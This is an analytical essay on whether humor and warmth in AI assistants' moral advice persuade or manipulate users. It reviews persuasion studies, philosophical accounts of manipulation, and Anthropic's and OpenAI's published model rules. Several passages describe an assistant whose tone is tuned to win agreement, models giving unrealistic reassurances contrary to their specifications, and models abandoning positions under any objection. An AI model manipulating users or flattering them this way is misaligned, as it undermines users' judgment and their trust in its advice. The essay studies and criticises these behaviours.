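*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) adapts a well-known psychological scheme of humor styles to chatbots. Affiliative humor eases tension and helps people get along. Self-defeating humor makes the speaker the butt of the joke. Aggressive humor covers sarcasm and teasing that disregard how the listener may feel. The paper leaves out a fourth style, in which people joke to keep up their own spirits, because it concerns the joker's feelings rather than behavior a user can observe.

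The line about the office printer cracking under questioning is affiliative, since it doesn't make fun of the man or his colleague. A self-mocking assistant might write:

> You should tell your manager that the mistake was yours. I realize this is easy advice from something that has never had a job to lose.

And a sarcastic one:

> You should tell your manager that the mistake was yours, unless the plan is to send your colleague flowers once she's been fired.

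In the self-mocking line, the assistant admits that it risks nothing by giving this advice. The man might respect the assistant for that, or he might take the admission as a reason to ignore the verdict. The sarcastic line differs from the neutral answer in more than tone, because it also contains an argument that she could lose the job if he stays silent.

### How a joke might persuade

People tend to like someone who makes them laugh, and that liking could make them more receptive to a moral message in the same ways as liking for a warm speaker. A joke also attracts attention, so listeners may take in more of the message. Getting the joke takes some mental effort, which leaves less for thinking of objections. But humor can also make a message less persuasive, mainly through discounting, in which listeners decide that the speaker was only joking and that the message needn't affect what they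 think.

A joke might make people object less to an AI's moral advice but also take it less seriously. These effects could cancel out in average acceptance and still leave people worse at judging advice. Suppose people accept 60% of well-supported advice and 30% of poorly supported advice from a serious assistant. Objections should weaken bad arguments more than good ones, so if a joke stops people from raising them, acceptance might rise to 65% for well-supported advice and 45% for poorly supported advice. If some people then dismiss the whole answer as a joke, both figures might fall by 10 points, to 55% and 35%. With equal amounts of each kind of advice, average acceptance would be 45% with or without the joke, but the gap between the two acceptance rates would shrink from 30 points to 20.

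### Comedy routines as arguments

In *All Joking Aside*, Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) looked for these effects. In their first study, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Humor was correlated with more liking for the source, closer reading and less arguing back, but also with more discounting. These correlations changed little when the researchers controlled for how strongly students felt about the issue, but they don't establish that humor was the cause.

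In the second study, an experiment, 204 undergraduates received a message taken from a Chris Rock routine that criticized the profit motive in medical research. The researchers varied how funny the message was and whether it named Rock as its source. Students discounted the funny versions more than the serious ones, although they processed both about equally deeply. The funny versions were no more persuasive at first.

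The funny transcript influenced students more a week later than when they first read it, a pattern called a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember a message after forgetting why they dismissed it. Better memory may also have contributed, since recall was about 62% for the funny versions and 39% for the serious ones.

Nabi and colleagues suggest that people may read a funny message attentively but not critically, and then dismiss it as irrelevant to their opinion. This would be a bad way to take moral advice. A man given funny advice to confess, for example, would not have checked whether the reasons were good, and a week later he might find the advice more convincing without having thought about it again.

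The study also shows how hard it can be to separate a joke from its argument. In one monologue, Maher argued that gun policy should be based on the guns of the American founders' time, which were muskets. The researchers struggled to write a serious version for comparison, because a sober proposal to let Americans carry muskets would sound ridiculous. If they had used more sensible arguments, the two versions would have differed in content as well as humor.

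### Average effects of humor

Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, combined 89 studies of humor and persuasion. This table shows the average correlations, with their squares as a rough guide to how much of the variation humor explained:

| Outcome | Correlation with humor | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall persuasion | .13 | 1.7% |
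| Knowledge | .23 | 5.3% |
| Attitudes | .12 | 1.4% |
| Intention to act | .09 | 0.8% |

The figure for attitudes means that if one of two equal groups got a funny message and the other a serious one, a random person from the first group would have a more favorable attitude than a random person from the second about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The correlation with action is even weaker, and it concerns only what people intended to do. On these averages, a joke would help the man remember the advice more than it would help him follow it.

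These averages combine jokes with different effects. Walter and colleagues found that humor related to the message worked better for people who were highly involved in the issue, as the man is. The sarcastic line about flowers is more closely related to his problem than the printer is, so it might persuade him more if it didn't offend him. They also found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humor up to a point and then fell. They found no support for a sleeper effect, so the delayed change in the Chris Rock experiment may not be typical.

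It is unclear how much of even these small effects comes from humor itself. Miczo and Zhao, in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 47 articles and found that most of the experiments compared a funny item with an unfunny one instead of varying the humor within one message. The two items can differ in many other ways, as Maher's muskets illustrate.

Satire is closer to moral criticism than most advertising is. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022), a meta-analysis covering 22,969 people, found that audiences discounted satirical news more than regular news, and it found only limited evidence that satire persuaded them.

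Research on health messages is more favorable to humor. *Health message outcomes of humor appeals*, a review of 62 experiments, concludes that humor can influence attitudes and behavior but advises caution when the health risk is severe or affects vulnerable people. By analogy, a joke might suit advice about a forgotten birthday better than advice about a colleague who could be fired. Nicholas Carcioppolo also found distinct groups of people who differed in how open they were to persuasion through humor, according to the University of Miami School of Communication's *Understanding the many uses of humor*.

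### Replies to racist posts

The nearest real-world comparison of a caring and a funny moral message comes from Twitter. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, studied 1,350 users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages in English. At random, each user got one of three kinds of public reply or none:

| Reply | Example | Users |
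|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Racist language really hurts African Americans | 259 |
| Warning | Your friends and family can see this too | 269 |
| Humor | A picture of an animal with the caption "Please stop tweeting" | 284 |
| None | – | 538 |

The replies came from six accounts that the researchers called "bots", although people controlled them. Each account had about 100 followers and a history of neutral posts, and did not indicate its owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality. The accounts replied within a day of the offending post. The researchers recorded whether users deleted that post or earlier ones, and over the next four weeks they tracked how much users posted, how much of it was xenophobic and how negative it was. They did not ask users about their views.

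Users who got the empathy reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original post than users who got no reply. They also sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic posts over the four weeks, a reduction of about a third according to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*. The funny reply and the warning had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes.

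The result for empathy is uncertain. After correction for the number of outcomes, the effect on deletion just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .053), and the fall in xenophobic posts was not significant either (p = .112). Users in the empathy group also sent about 92 fewer posts in total, and the xenophobic share of their posts did not fall significantly. Some of them may have spent less time on Twitter without changing how they thought about racism. Others may have deleted a post because a stranger had embarrassed them in public.

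The experiment also does not show that warmth works better than humor. The empathy reply was an appeal to care about the people the users had insulted, which is different from being warm toward the users themselves. It also included a moral reason to stop. The animal picture came with no such reason, and a caption telling people to stop tweeting could provoke reactance however cute the animal is. The researchers also compared each reply with no reply, rather than with the other replies. A fairer test of humor would have used a joke to make the point about hurting African Americans, though such a joke would probably be hard to write well.

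Cutting humor may work better when other people are watching. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyzed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years. Plain opinions without insults preceded the least hate, but sarcasm could also improve a discussion, especially when organized extreme groups were taking part. The study observed replies that people had chosen to write, so sarcasm may have appeared in discussions that would have improved anyway. The improvement may also have come from bystanders rather than the targets of the sarcasm, and there are no bystanders when someone talks privately to an assistant.

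### Funny chatbots and robots

Existing experiments on humorous AI mostly measure how much people like the system or what it wrote. None of the recent ones measured whether anyone accepted a moral judgment, and there may be no published experiment that does.

Dregger and colleagues had 172 people get film recommendations in German from a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot used affiliative, self-defeating or aggressive humor, was serious, or had no personality instructions. Aggressive humor lowered users' average satisfaction to 2.77, compared with 3.69 for the serious chatbot and 3.68 for the one without instructions. Affiliative humor scored 3.51, so kind jokes did not raise satisfaction, even in a conversation about films, where a joke can hardly trivialize the subject.

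Participants could only partly tell the humor styles apart. They rated the self-mocking chatbot's humor as at least as friendly (3.47) as that of the chatbot instructed to be friendly (3.04), so people may take self-mockery as a form of warmth. Aggressive humor gave participants less of a sense of being with a social partner than affiliative humor did, so sarcasm doesn't necessarily make an assistant seem more like a person.

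In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) tested gentle humor in messages meant to support healthier habits. Thirty-one people aged 61 to 82 each read four AI-written stories, two of them humorous, about someone overcoming a difficulty such as keeping up a walking routine. Separate raters scored the humorous stories about 2 points funnier on a scale from 0 to 10, but the participants did not find them significantly more or less relevant or authentic, and felt no more empathy for the narrator.

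The participants rated nearly everything highly, and more than half of the scores were the maximum of 7, so humor had little room to improve them. Their comments were more mixed. One said that humor made a narrator "more likable". Another, who generally enjoyed humor, thought some of the stories were "trying to be funny and clever". Since the researchers presented the stories as posts by other older adults, the comments don't show how people react to jokes they know come from a machine.

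People may like a joke less if it is labeled as AI-written. *A funny companion* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated jokes and guessed who had written them. They found the jokes they attributed to people the funniest and those they attributed to AI the least funny. But they also tended to guess that a bad joke came from an AI, so the low ratings may partly explain the guesses rather than result from them. The same paper cites evidence that people appreciate AI humor more as they see more of it.

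Quan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a chatbot with an affiliative sense of humor increased younger adults' physical activity over ten days by making them more engaged. This is the best sign that a funny chatbot can affect behavior, and it supports the idea that humor can keep people in a conversation long enough for advice to help. But most people already believe that exercise is good for them, so the chatbot had to motivate them more than change their minds. A chatbot advising the man at work may first have to convince him that he ought to confess.

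Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to test whether humor suits small errors better than serious ones. Participants will work with a simulated warehouse robot that makes a mild or severe mistake and then apologizes, with or without a joke. The researchers predict that a funny apology will restore more trust after a mild mistake, but that its advantage will shrink or reverse after a severe mistake. They have no results yet. The robot will joke about its own mistake, whereas an assistant making a moral judgment would be joking about someone else's wrongdoing.

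### The joke about the printer

The printer joke lets the man laugh at something other than himself. It presents a frightening meeting with his manager as a scene from a detective comedy, and he may feel less accused than if he were simply told to confess. If he then reads on about his colleague, the joke has helped get him to read the reasons for confessing.

The joke also slightly changes those reasons. Suggesting that the printer might crack under questioning implies that he should confess before the evidence comes out and someone catches him, whereas the neutral answer puts his colleague first. A reader who remembers only the joke could reach the right verdict for a worse reason, and he might drop it once he felt sure that nobody would find out.

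The joke could make the confession seem less daunting, and a man who expects an awkward ten minutes is more likely to go through with it than one who expects a disaster. But it could just as easily make the wrong seem less serious, which would give him less reason to confess. Or he may be too upset to find it funny and conclude that the assistant hasn't understood him. Quan and colleagues cite research showing that language models can misjudge when humor is appropriate in emotionally sensitive conversations.

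It is also hard to argue with a joke. The printer line contains no claim that he could dispute, and the natural response is another joke, such as that the printer has a good lawyer. The conversation could then drift away from his colleague. The sentences after the joke state the reasons plainly, so he can still object to them. With the sarcastic version, he would have to spell out the accusation himself before he could reply that she probably won't be fired, and he might feel humorless for taking the sarcasm literally.

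The assistant could avoid most of these problems by giving its verdict and reasons seriously, answering his objections, and saving the printer joke until he has decided to confess and is nervously rewriting his first sentence to his manager. By then the joke can no longer distract him from judging the advice, and he may need the laugh more.

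## Whether using warmth to win acceptance is manipulation

If an assistant waits to joke until a user has decided, the user can judge its advice by the reasons given. An assistant that jokes or sympathizes in order to win agreement seems to treat the user worse, even if its advice is just as good, and many people would call this manipulation. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some of their definitions would cover almost any kind remark, while others would leave out a tone that a company had designed to make people agree.

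### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a list of tactics that a man called Irving might try on Tonya after failing to convince her with reasons. The first is charming her into wanting to please him. Others include nagging, guilt trips and exaggeration, and it is hard to say what all these tactics have in common.

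One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that work without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. None of Irving's tactics would qualify, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. A looser version counts every non-rational influence on someone's thinking, but that would make dressing up for a job interview manipulation, since a good suit is little evidence of what a person is usually like.

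Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. If an assistant made the man feel that letting his colleague take the blame was trivial, his feeling would not suit the situation, even if the assistant had told him nothing false. Philosophers who accept this account disagree about whether the resulting belief or emotion must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator must think it is.

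Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They say it works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Their definition fits many online tricks, but people also call nagging and peer pressure manipulative, and these can be obvious to the person being influenced. Other philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a phone doesn't hide their intention either.

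Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent because they use whatever method gets the result, without caring whether it reveals any reason to do what they want. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that the trickery account handles many standard cases but "fails where it matters most". The negligence account would cover people the trickery account seems to miss. Someone who only wants a yes may have no wish to mislead anybody, and would be just as happy to get it honestly.

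### A doctor, a salesman and two assistants

Suppose a doctor advises a patient to take a drug he needs. She is kind because she cares about him, explains what the drug does, and would be just as kind if he refused. A salesman, by contrast, is charming to anyone who might buy a car and cold to everyone else. Two AI assistants might sound exactly alike to a user even though their developers chose their tone for different reasons. One developer trained its assistant to respond to distress with concern, whatever it goes on to advise. The other tried out many tones and kept the one that led the most users to agree with the assistant's verdicts.

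The accounts give different answers about who is manipulating people:

| Account | Kind doctor | Charming salesman | AI trained to show concern | AI tuned for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason, literally | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Depends on what users come to believe | Depends on the version |
| Hidden exploitation | No | Probably not | No, if users know how it works | Yes |
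| Negligence | No | Yes | No, if the developer checks its effects | Yes |

Neither version of the first account is much help, because each gives the same answer for everyone.

On the trickery account, the salesman is manipulative because he wants the customer to believe, falsely, that he likes her. Whether the assistant trained to show concern is also manipulative depends largely on what the man concludes from its manner. He may come to believe that someone is worried about him when nobody is. Or he may take the sympathy as a polite convention, like the "Dear" at the start of a letter, and believe nothing false.

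The assistant tuned for agreement is a harder case for this account than it looks. If its developer sincerely thinks the verdicts are right, he may see nothing faulty in users' agreeing with them. He is then not manipulating anyone on Noggle's original version, which depends on what the influencer considers faulty. If manipulation requires only that the fault be real, he manipulates users whenever they end up more confident than the reasons justify.

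An assistant tuned to be warm differs from a charming salesman because its influence is hidden. Customers know that salesmen are charming in order to sell, and they can allow for it. Users can see that the assistant is warm, but they can't see that its developer chose this warmth because it made people agree.

Klenk's account has an advantage for AI because it doesn't require anyone to plan the manipulation. Suppose a company trains a model on users' ratings, and users rate answers more highly when the tone makes them feel sure of themselves. Training could then produce the tuned assistant's manner without anyone at the company deciding to seek agreement. A critic who had to show an intention to mislead would have trouble doing so, and it is unclear whether the model has intentions at all. But the critic could still ask whether the company had checked how the tone affected people.

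The account may be too broad, though. Someone who smiles whenever he asks a favor seldom considers whether his smile gives anyone a reason to help, and it would be harsh to call him a manipulator. The charge of negligence seems fairer when made against a company that can measure its influence than against a person who is friendly by habit.

Another view treats manipulation as pressure, and a small change would make the kind doctor a manipulator on this view too. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him or her. The patient isn't convinced that he needs the drug but takes it to stay on good terms. A warm assistant might exert a little of this pressure if the man felt that ignoring its advice would let it down.

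### The charge, premise by premise

A critic of warm assistants could put the charge like this:

1. Warmth makes people more likely to accept an AI's moral verdicts.
2. It does this without adding any reason to accept them.
3. An influence that adds no reasons gets round people's scrutiny.
4. Getting round people's scrutiny is wrongful manipulation.

If all four are true, it follows that using warmth to win acceptance is wrongful manipulation.

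Existing experiments give the first premise little support, since none found that added warmth alone made people accept more of an AI's advice. The critic can answer that these experiments were small and tested tones written by researchers. A developer who compared hundreds of tones on real users might find one that worked much better. The critic can also cite Noggle, who defines manipulation as trying to make people fall short. On his account, a company could be guilty of it even if its tone changed nobody's mind. This argument would not apply to a company that made its assistant warm for another reason, such as to make it pleasant to use.

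The second premise leaves out that a speaker's manner can be evidence. A friend's long record of kindness is some reason to trust his advice, although an AI's warmth is much weaker evidence of good judgment. Warm answers also contain sentences that are relevant to the decision. "Making a mistake doesn't make you a bad person" is true, and the man may need to hear it if he is staying silent because he thinks confessing would prove he is worthless.

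A rough test of whether a sentence adds a reason is whether it would fit equally well before the opposite verdict. "I'm sorry, this sounds like a horrible week" could precede advice to confess or to keep quiet, so it supports neither. "You clearly care about doing the right thing" is more troubling because it pushes the man toward confessing, and the assistant has little evidence for it beyond the fact that he asked. Claudia Mills describes manipulators as people who knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones, and a compliment used as a reason comes close to that. The second premise is therefore true of only some warm wording.

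The third premise is the weakest. Warmth might help people check an argument without adding reasons to it, as reading glasses do. It could make a frightened or defensive person willing to read what he would otherwise dismiss. Much ordinary moral persuasion also relies on feeling. An appeal to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine being on the receiving end, and it would be strange to call every such appeal manipulative.

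The critic can reply that people who are less defensive may accept poor reasons along with good ones. That is possible, but it needs evidence, and it applies to particular tones, not to everything that adds no reasons. The third premise should therefore be narrowed to the claim that a tone bypasses scrutiny to the extent that it makes people accept more verdicts that are poorly supported.

Measuring discernment alone is not quite enough to identify manipulation. Suppose a warm tone raises acceptance of well-supported advice from 60% to 70% and of poorly supported advice from 30% to 40%. The gap is still 30 points, so people distinguish good advice from bad as well as they did before. But ten more people in every hundred now accept the poor advice because of its tone, not its content. On Klenk's account, a developer who knew this and kept the tone because it increased agreement would be manipulating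 people.

Defenders of warm assistants may object that no tone is neutral. A curt answer also affects people, and a dry excuse can sound more impartial than a gushing one. Since every answer must have some tone, they could say, a company does nothing wrong by choosing a warm one. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes in how someone presents a choice, argue similarly. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its 90% survival rate, by its 10% fatality rate, or by both, with one figure first.

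The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the objection that influence is unavoidable with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a company has to choose some tone, but it can choose one because users understand the answers better or because they agree more often. The need to choose a tone justifies only the first choice.

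The fourth premise raises the question of whether a good verdict can excuse the method. If the man confesses, his colleague keeps her good name, and he may be glad of it a year later. But few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. People who learn that a nudge is helpful still worry that it is manipulative. Massimo Renzo counts it as manipulation to get someone to do something for the wrong reason, even if he has good reason to do it. A man who confessed only to please a kind assistant would be an example.

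The fact that a method is manipulative doesn't always settle whether to use it. Most people would forgive an interrogator who tricked a terrorist into revealing where he had hidden a bomb. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work as well. The man's assistant always has an honest method, because it can tell him plainly what his silence is doing to his colleague. He might not listen, but the decision is his, and her job is a much smaller stake than the lives a bomb could take.

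Shlomo Cohen objects to the fourth premise because he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He considers it manipulation to soothe someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes more smoothly. Much of what a warm assistant does would then be harmless manipulation. The dispute is partly about the word "manipulation", since Cohen still has to explain which manipulation is wrong. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether that feature is a problem.

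The worry about warm assistants is that their tone makes people accept moral judgments that the reasons given don't support. The charge of manipulation fails against warmth in itself, because the third premise is false as a general claim. The charge is much stronger against a developer who chooses a tone because it makes people agree and never asks how it affects their judgment.

### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

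Moral advice may also call for more care than other advice. A man can simply believe a mechanic who tells him that his brakes are worn, but something seems to be missing if he believes that he ought to confess only because an assistant told him so. Sarah McGrath discusses this difference in *The Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2009). The cases that puzzle philosophers are those where a person already knows the relevant facts and takes someone else's word only for the moral conclusion.

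Alison Hills's explanation, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that moral knowledge matters less than understanding why an act is right or wrong. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in his own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. If a reliable adviser told the man that he should confess, he could know that he should without understanding why. The next month he might let an intern take the blame for a late report, because nobody had told him that this was the same wrong. Hills also thinks that doing the right thing for the right reasons deserves a kind of credit that following instructions does not.

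David Enoch disagrees in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He argues that if someone else is more likely to be right, a person who relies on his own judgment takes an extra risk of wronging others. The man's colleague could fairly complain if she lost her job because he wanted to work out the ethics for himself. Enoch doesn't think the value of understanding justifies putting other people at that risk.

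Enoch seems to have the better case about the man's decision this week, since the colleague's job matters more than whether the man earns full moral credit. But Enoch's argument applies only when the man has good grounds for thinking the adviser is more reliable than he is. McGrath points out that these grounds are hard to get in ethics. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but they have no similar way to check a moral adviser without relying on their own moral judgments.

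Someone who can't consult an adviser's track record may rely on how good the adviser seems, and warmth can affect that impression. So even Enoch's defense of deference doesn't support someone who follows an assistant because it was nice to him, since he lacks the evidence that makes deference sensible.

Hills doesn't object to people treating moral advice as something to think about and test against their own view of the case. A warm tone could help them do so if it keeps them reading until they understand the point, but it would be a poor substitute for that understanding if it made them feel they no longer needed it.

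### One manner, very many people

An assistant with one persona pushes everyone who asks similar questions in a similar direction. A charming friend influences only a few people, and other charming friends with different opinions partly offset that influence.

Even a tiny effect reaches many people. Suppose that one in a hundred of ChatGPT's billion weekly users asks a moral question each week, and that a warmer tone leads one in a hundred of those to accept a verdict they would otherwise have rejected. That would be 100,000 people a week. No experiment described so far could detect a change of one percentage point.

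In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should be careful about nudging people toward its own views, because an AI that does this could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make people's views more alike. They also suggest treating an answer as a policy, by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message.

If a persona makes people's moral views more alike, it matters whose views they come to share. Lawfare objects that the constitution's values center on the autonomous individual and are those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. This may make little difference in the man's case, because few moral traditions approve of letting a colleague take the blame. It could matter much more to someone asking whether to move abroad against her parents' wishes. If she finds the assistant kind, she might take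 its view of family duty for common sense.

An innocent influence doesn't become manipulation because it reaches more people. If a tone helps people weigh reasons, it does more good when it helps a million of them. But scale does raise the standard of care. A company with a billion users can test whether its AI's manner misleads people, which a friend can't do about his own, so the company has less excuse for not knowing.

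### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from training the model on a simple list of rules. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This is the first of the four accounts, and most of the difficulty in applying it is deciding which means are "illegitimate".

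Their list of legitimate methods relies on other accounts. Claude may offer evidence, demonstrations and arguments, and may appeal to emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant", which is close to Noggle's ideal that emotions should suit the situation. An assistant could therefore describe what the week has been like for the man's colleague, provided the description was true. Claude may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, a rule that resembles the account of Susser and his colleagues.

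Askell and Carlsmith propose a test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if he found out, this is a red flag. A company could apply the same test to its choice of tone. Most users probably wouldn't mind learning that the company made its AI gentle because upset people then read more of the answer, but they might well mind learning that it did so because they then agree with the AI.

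The model may be unable to apply this test itself. Claude can consider whether a sentence in its answer is misleading, but it may not know why its training favored a caring tone over a plain one. The problem with the tuned assistant is how the developer selected its tone, and the assistant could follow every rule about honesty in conversation without correcting that problem.

Anthropic's rules allow kindness to affect what Claude emphasizes, but they don't allow even a white lie to make someone feel better. In one example, a person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether anything could have saved it. Claude can say that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were and that grief reflects how much the person cared, but it shouldn't claim that nothing could have saved the pet. By the same standard, it could tell the man that many people panic after a mistake, but not that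 his silence is harmless.

The constitution also discourages Claude from lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. The man has asked, so he should get an honest assessment, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". But they also want it to be wary of promoting its own views and to let people reach their own conclusions. An assistant can't fully do both when the person asking for a verdict is likely to adopt whatever it says.

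OpenAI's Model Spec has changed a good deal on this subject. A May 2024 draft included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*. Read strictly, this would stop an assistant from urging the man to confess if he was leaning toward silence, however good its reasons. All four accounts are less strict, since they allow rational persuasion.

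The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which made warmth part of the default style, also included a rule against sycophancy, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Another rule barred the assistant from steering users toward an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. This rule concerns the purpose of the influence, whereas Anthropic's definition concerns the method. The rule fits best with the view that manipulators hide their intentions. If nobody at OpenAI had intended the tuned assistant to seek agreement, the assistant might not seem to have an agenda.

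Later changes deal more directly with warmth. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 update for users who are distressed or hold ungrounded beliefs. The assistant is meant to respond by "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas", which separates warmth from agreement. The update also discourages language that could make people emotionally reliant on the assistant, which limits the pressure they might feel to please it.

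OpenAI is more reserved than Anthropic on moral questions in general. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it is wary of having its models adjudicate morality at a very broad level. A model that gives fewer verdicts has fewer chances to make them persuasive by being nice. But reticence also affects what people do. If the man is inclined to keep quiet and the assistant politely declines to take a side, he will probably keep quiet.

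OpenAI also commits there not to use ChatGPT's system messages, which are standing instructions to the model, to compromise the model's objectivity. This commitment binds the company as well as the model, and a rule about tuning an assistant's tone would also have to bind the company. A similar promise not to choose a tone because it wins agreement would cover the tuned assistant.

Both companies treat humor mainly as a matter of character or style. But Anthropic's honesty rules forbid creating a false impression through framing or emphasis, so they would still apply to a joke that made what the man did seem less wrong than it was, even if the joke contained no false statements.

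Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications, using other models as judges, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. For example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule on rational optimism by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement. Both models are old now, but a model trained to reassure people might still promise the man that his manager will understand.

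### Giving reasons before the verdict

An assistant could present the considerations first and its conclusion last. A chatbot's verdict seems to sway people less once they have given their own answer, so it may help to form a view before hearing someone else's. The assistant might write:

> Your colleague is taking the blame for something she didn't do, and only you can put that right. If you own up, though, you could lose your job. I have a view, but how do you weigh those two things?

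The man now has to do some of the weighing himself, which Hills also thinks he would miss by taking the assistant's word. If he then reads a warm verdict, he can compare it with the judgment he has already formed.

Delaying the verdict has drawbacks. Someone who wants a quick answer may find the question evasive, and a refusal is clearer when it comes first. The delay also protects nobody if the assistant slants the considerations so heavily that the verdict is obvious in advance.

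### Inviting objections

People see little point in arguing with an AI, so an assistant could ask what it has overlooked and show that a good answer would change its mind. A general "let me know if you disagree" probably won't help much, because it sounds like a courtesy.

The danger is that the assistant gives way to any objection, good or bad, as models in the *FIGS* benchmark often did after their first reply. One remedy would be for the assistant to say in advance what would change its verdict:

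> I'd think differently if your manager already knew what had happened or your colleague had agreed to take responsibility, but not just because telling him will be unpleasant.

This gives the man something specific to dispute. It also makes it easier to notice if the assistant later abandons its position for a reason it has already rejected. The wording can be as kind as the developer likes, because the conditions don't depend on it.

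### Letting users choose the tone

People can adjust ChatGPT's warmth in OpenAI's settings, and they can ask Claude for harsh feedback. Someone who has chosen a warm tone knows that it is a setting, so its influence is less hidden. They have also accepted that influence to some extent, much as theatergoers accept that actors will play on their emotions.

A user who chooses a friendly manner hasn't thereby agreed to be easier to convince. He may choose it because it is pleasant, without knowing that it may affect his judgment. Many people probably never open the menu that offers the choice, so they get whatever manner the company chose.

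A button that restates an answer in plain language might help more than a permanent setting. If an answer told the man that he clearly cares about doing the right thing, he could press the button to see the same verdict and reasons without the compliment. If he then found the verdict much less convincing, that would suggest the tone had been persuading him, though the plain version might also be less convincing because it was curt or because he read it second.

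### Testing whether a tone lowers discernment

None of these measures shows whether a tone affects people's judgment. To find out, a developer would need to test the tone before release by giving volunteers good and poor arguments for the same verdict in both the new tone and the old one.

The developer would check whether discernment had fallen and whether people accepted more of the poor arguments than before. The test should also measure confidence, because some people may already agree with the verdict and only become surer of it.

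A test could also measure the understanding that Hills values. A few weeks later, the developer could ask participants to explain the verdict in their own words and to judge a new case with the same moral structure. If readers of the warm answer agreed with it more but did worse on the new case, the tone would have increased their agreement without helping them understand the reasons for the verdict.

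Such a test might need roughly 2,800 people, which is far too many for a student's thesis, though a company the size of OpenAI could easily recruit them. Researchers should get participants' consent and tell them afterwards which arguments were poor, since some may be facing a similar decision.

A company could easily misuse this test, because the data that show which tone misleads people also show which tone wins the most agreement. A commercial team might prefer to use the data to win agreement, and so produce the tuned assistant. The developer should therefore commit, before seeing any results, to rejecting a tone that makes poor arguments more convincing, however much users like it. An outside group could hold that commitment and the data.
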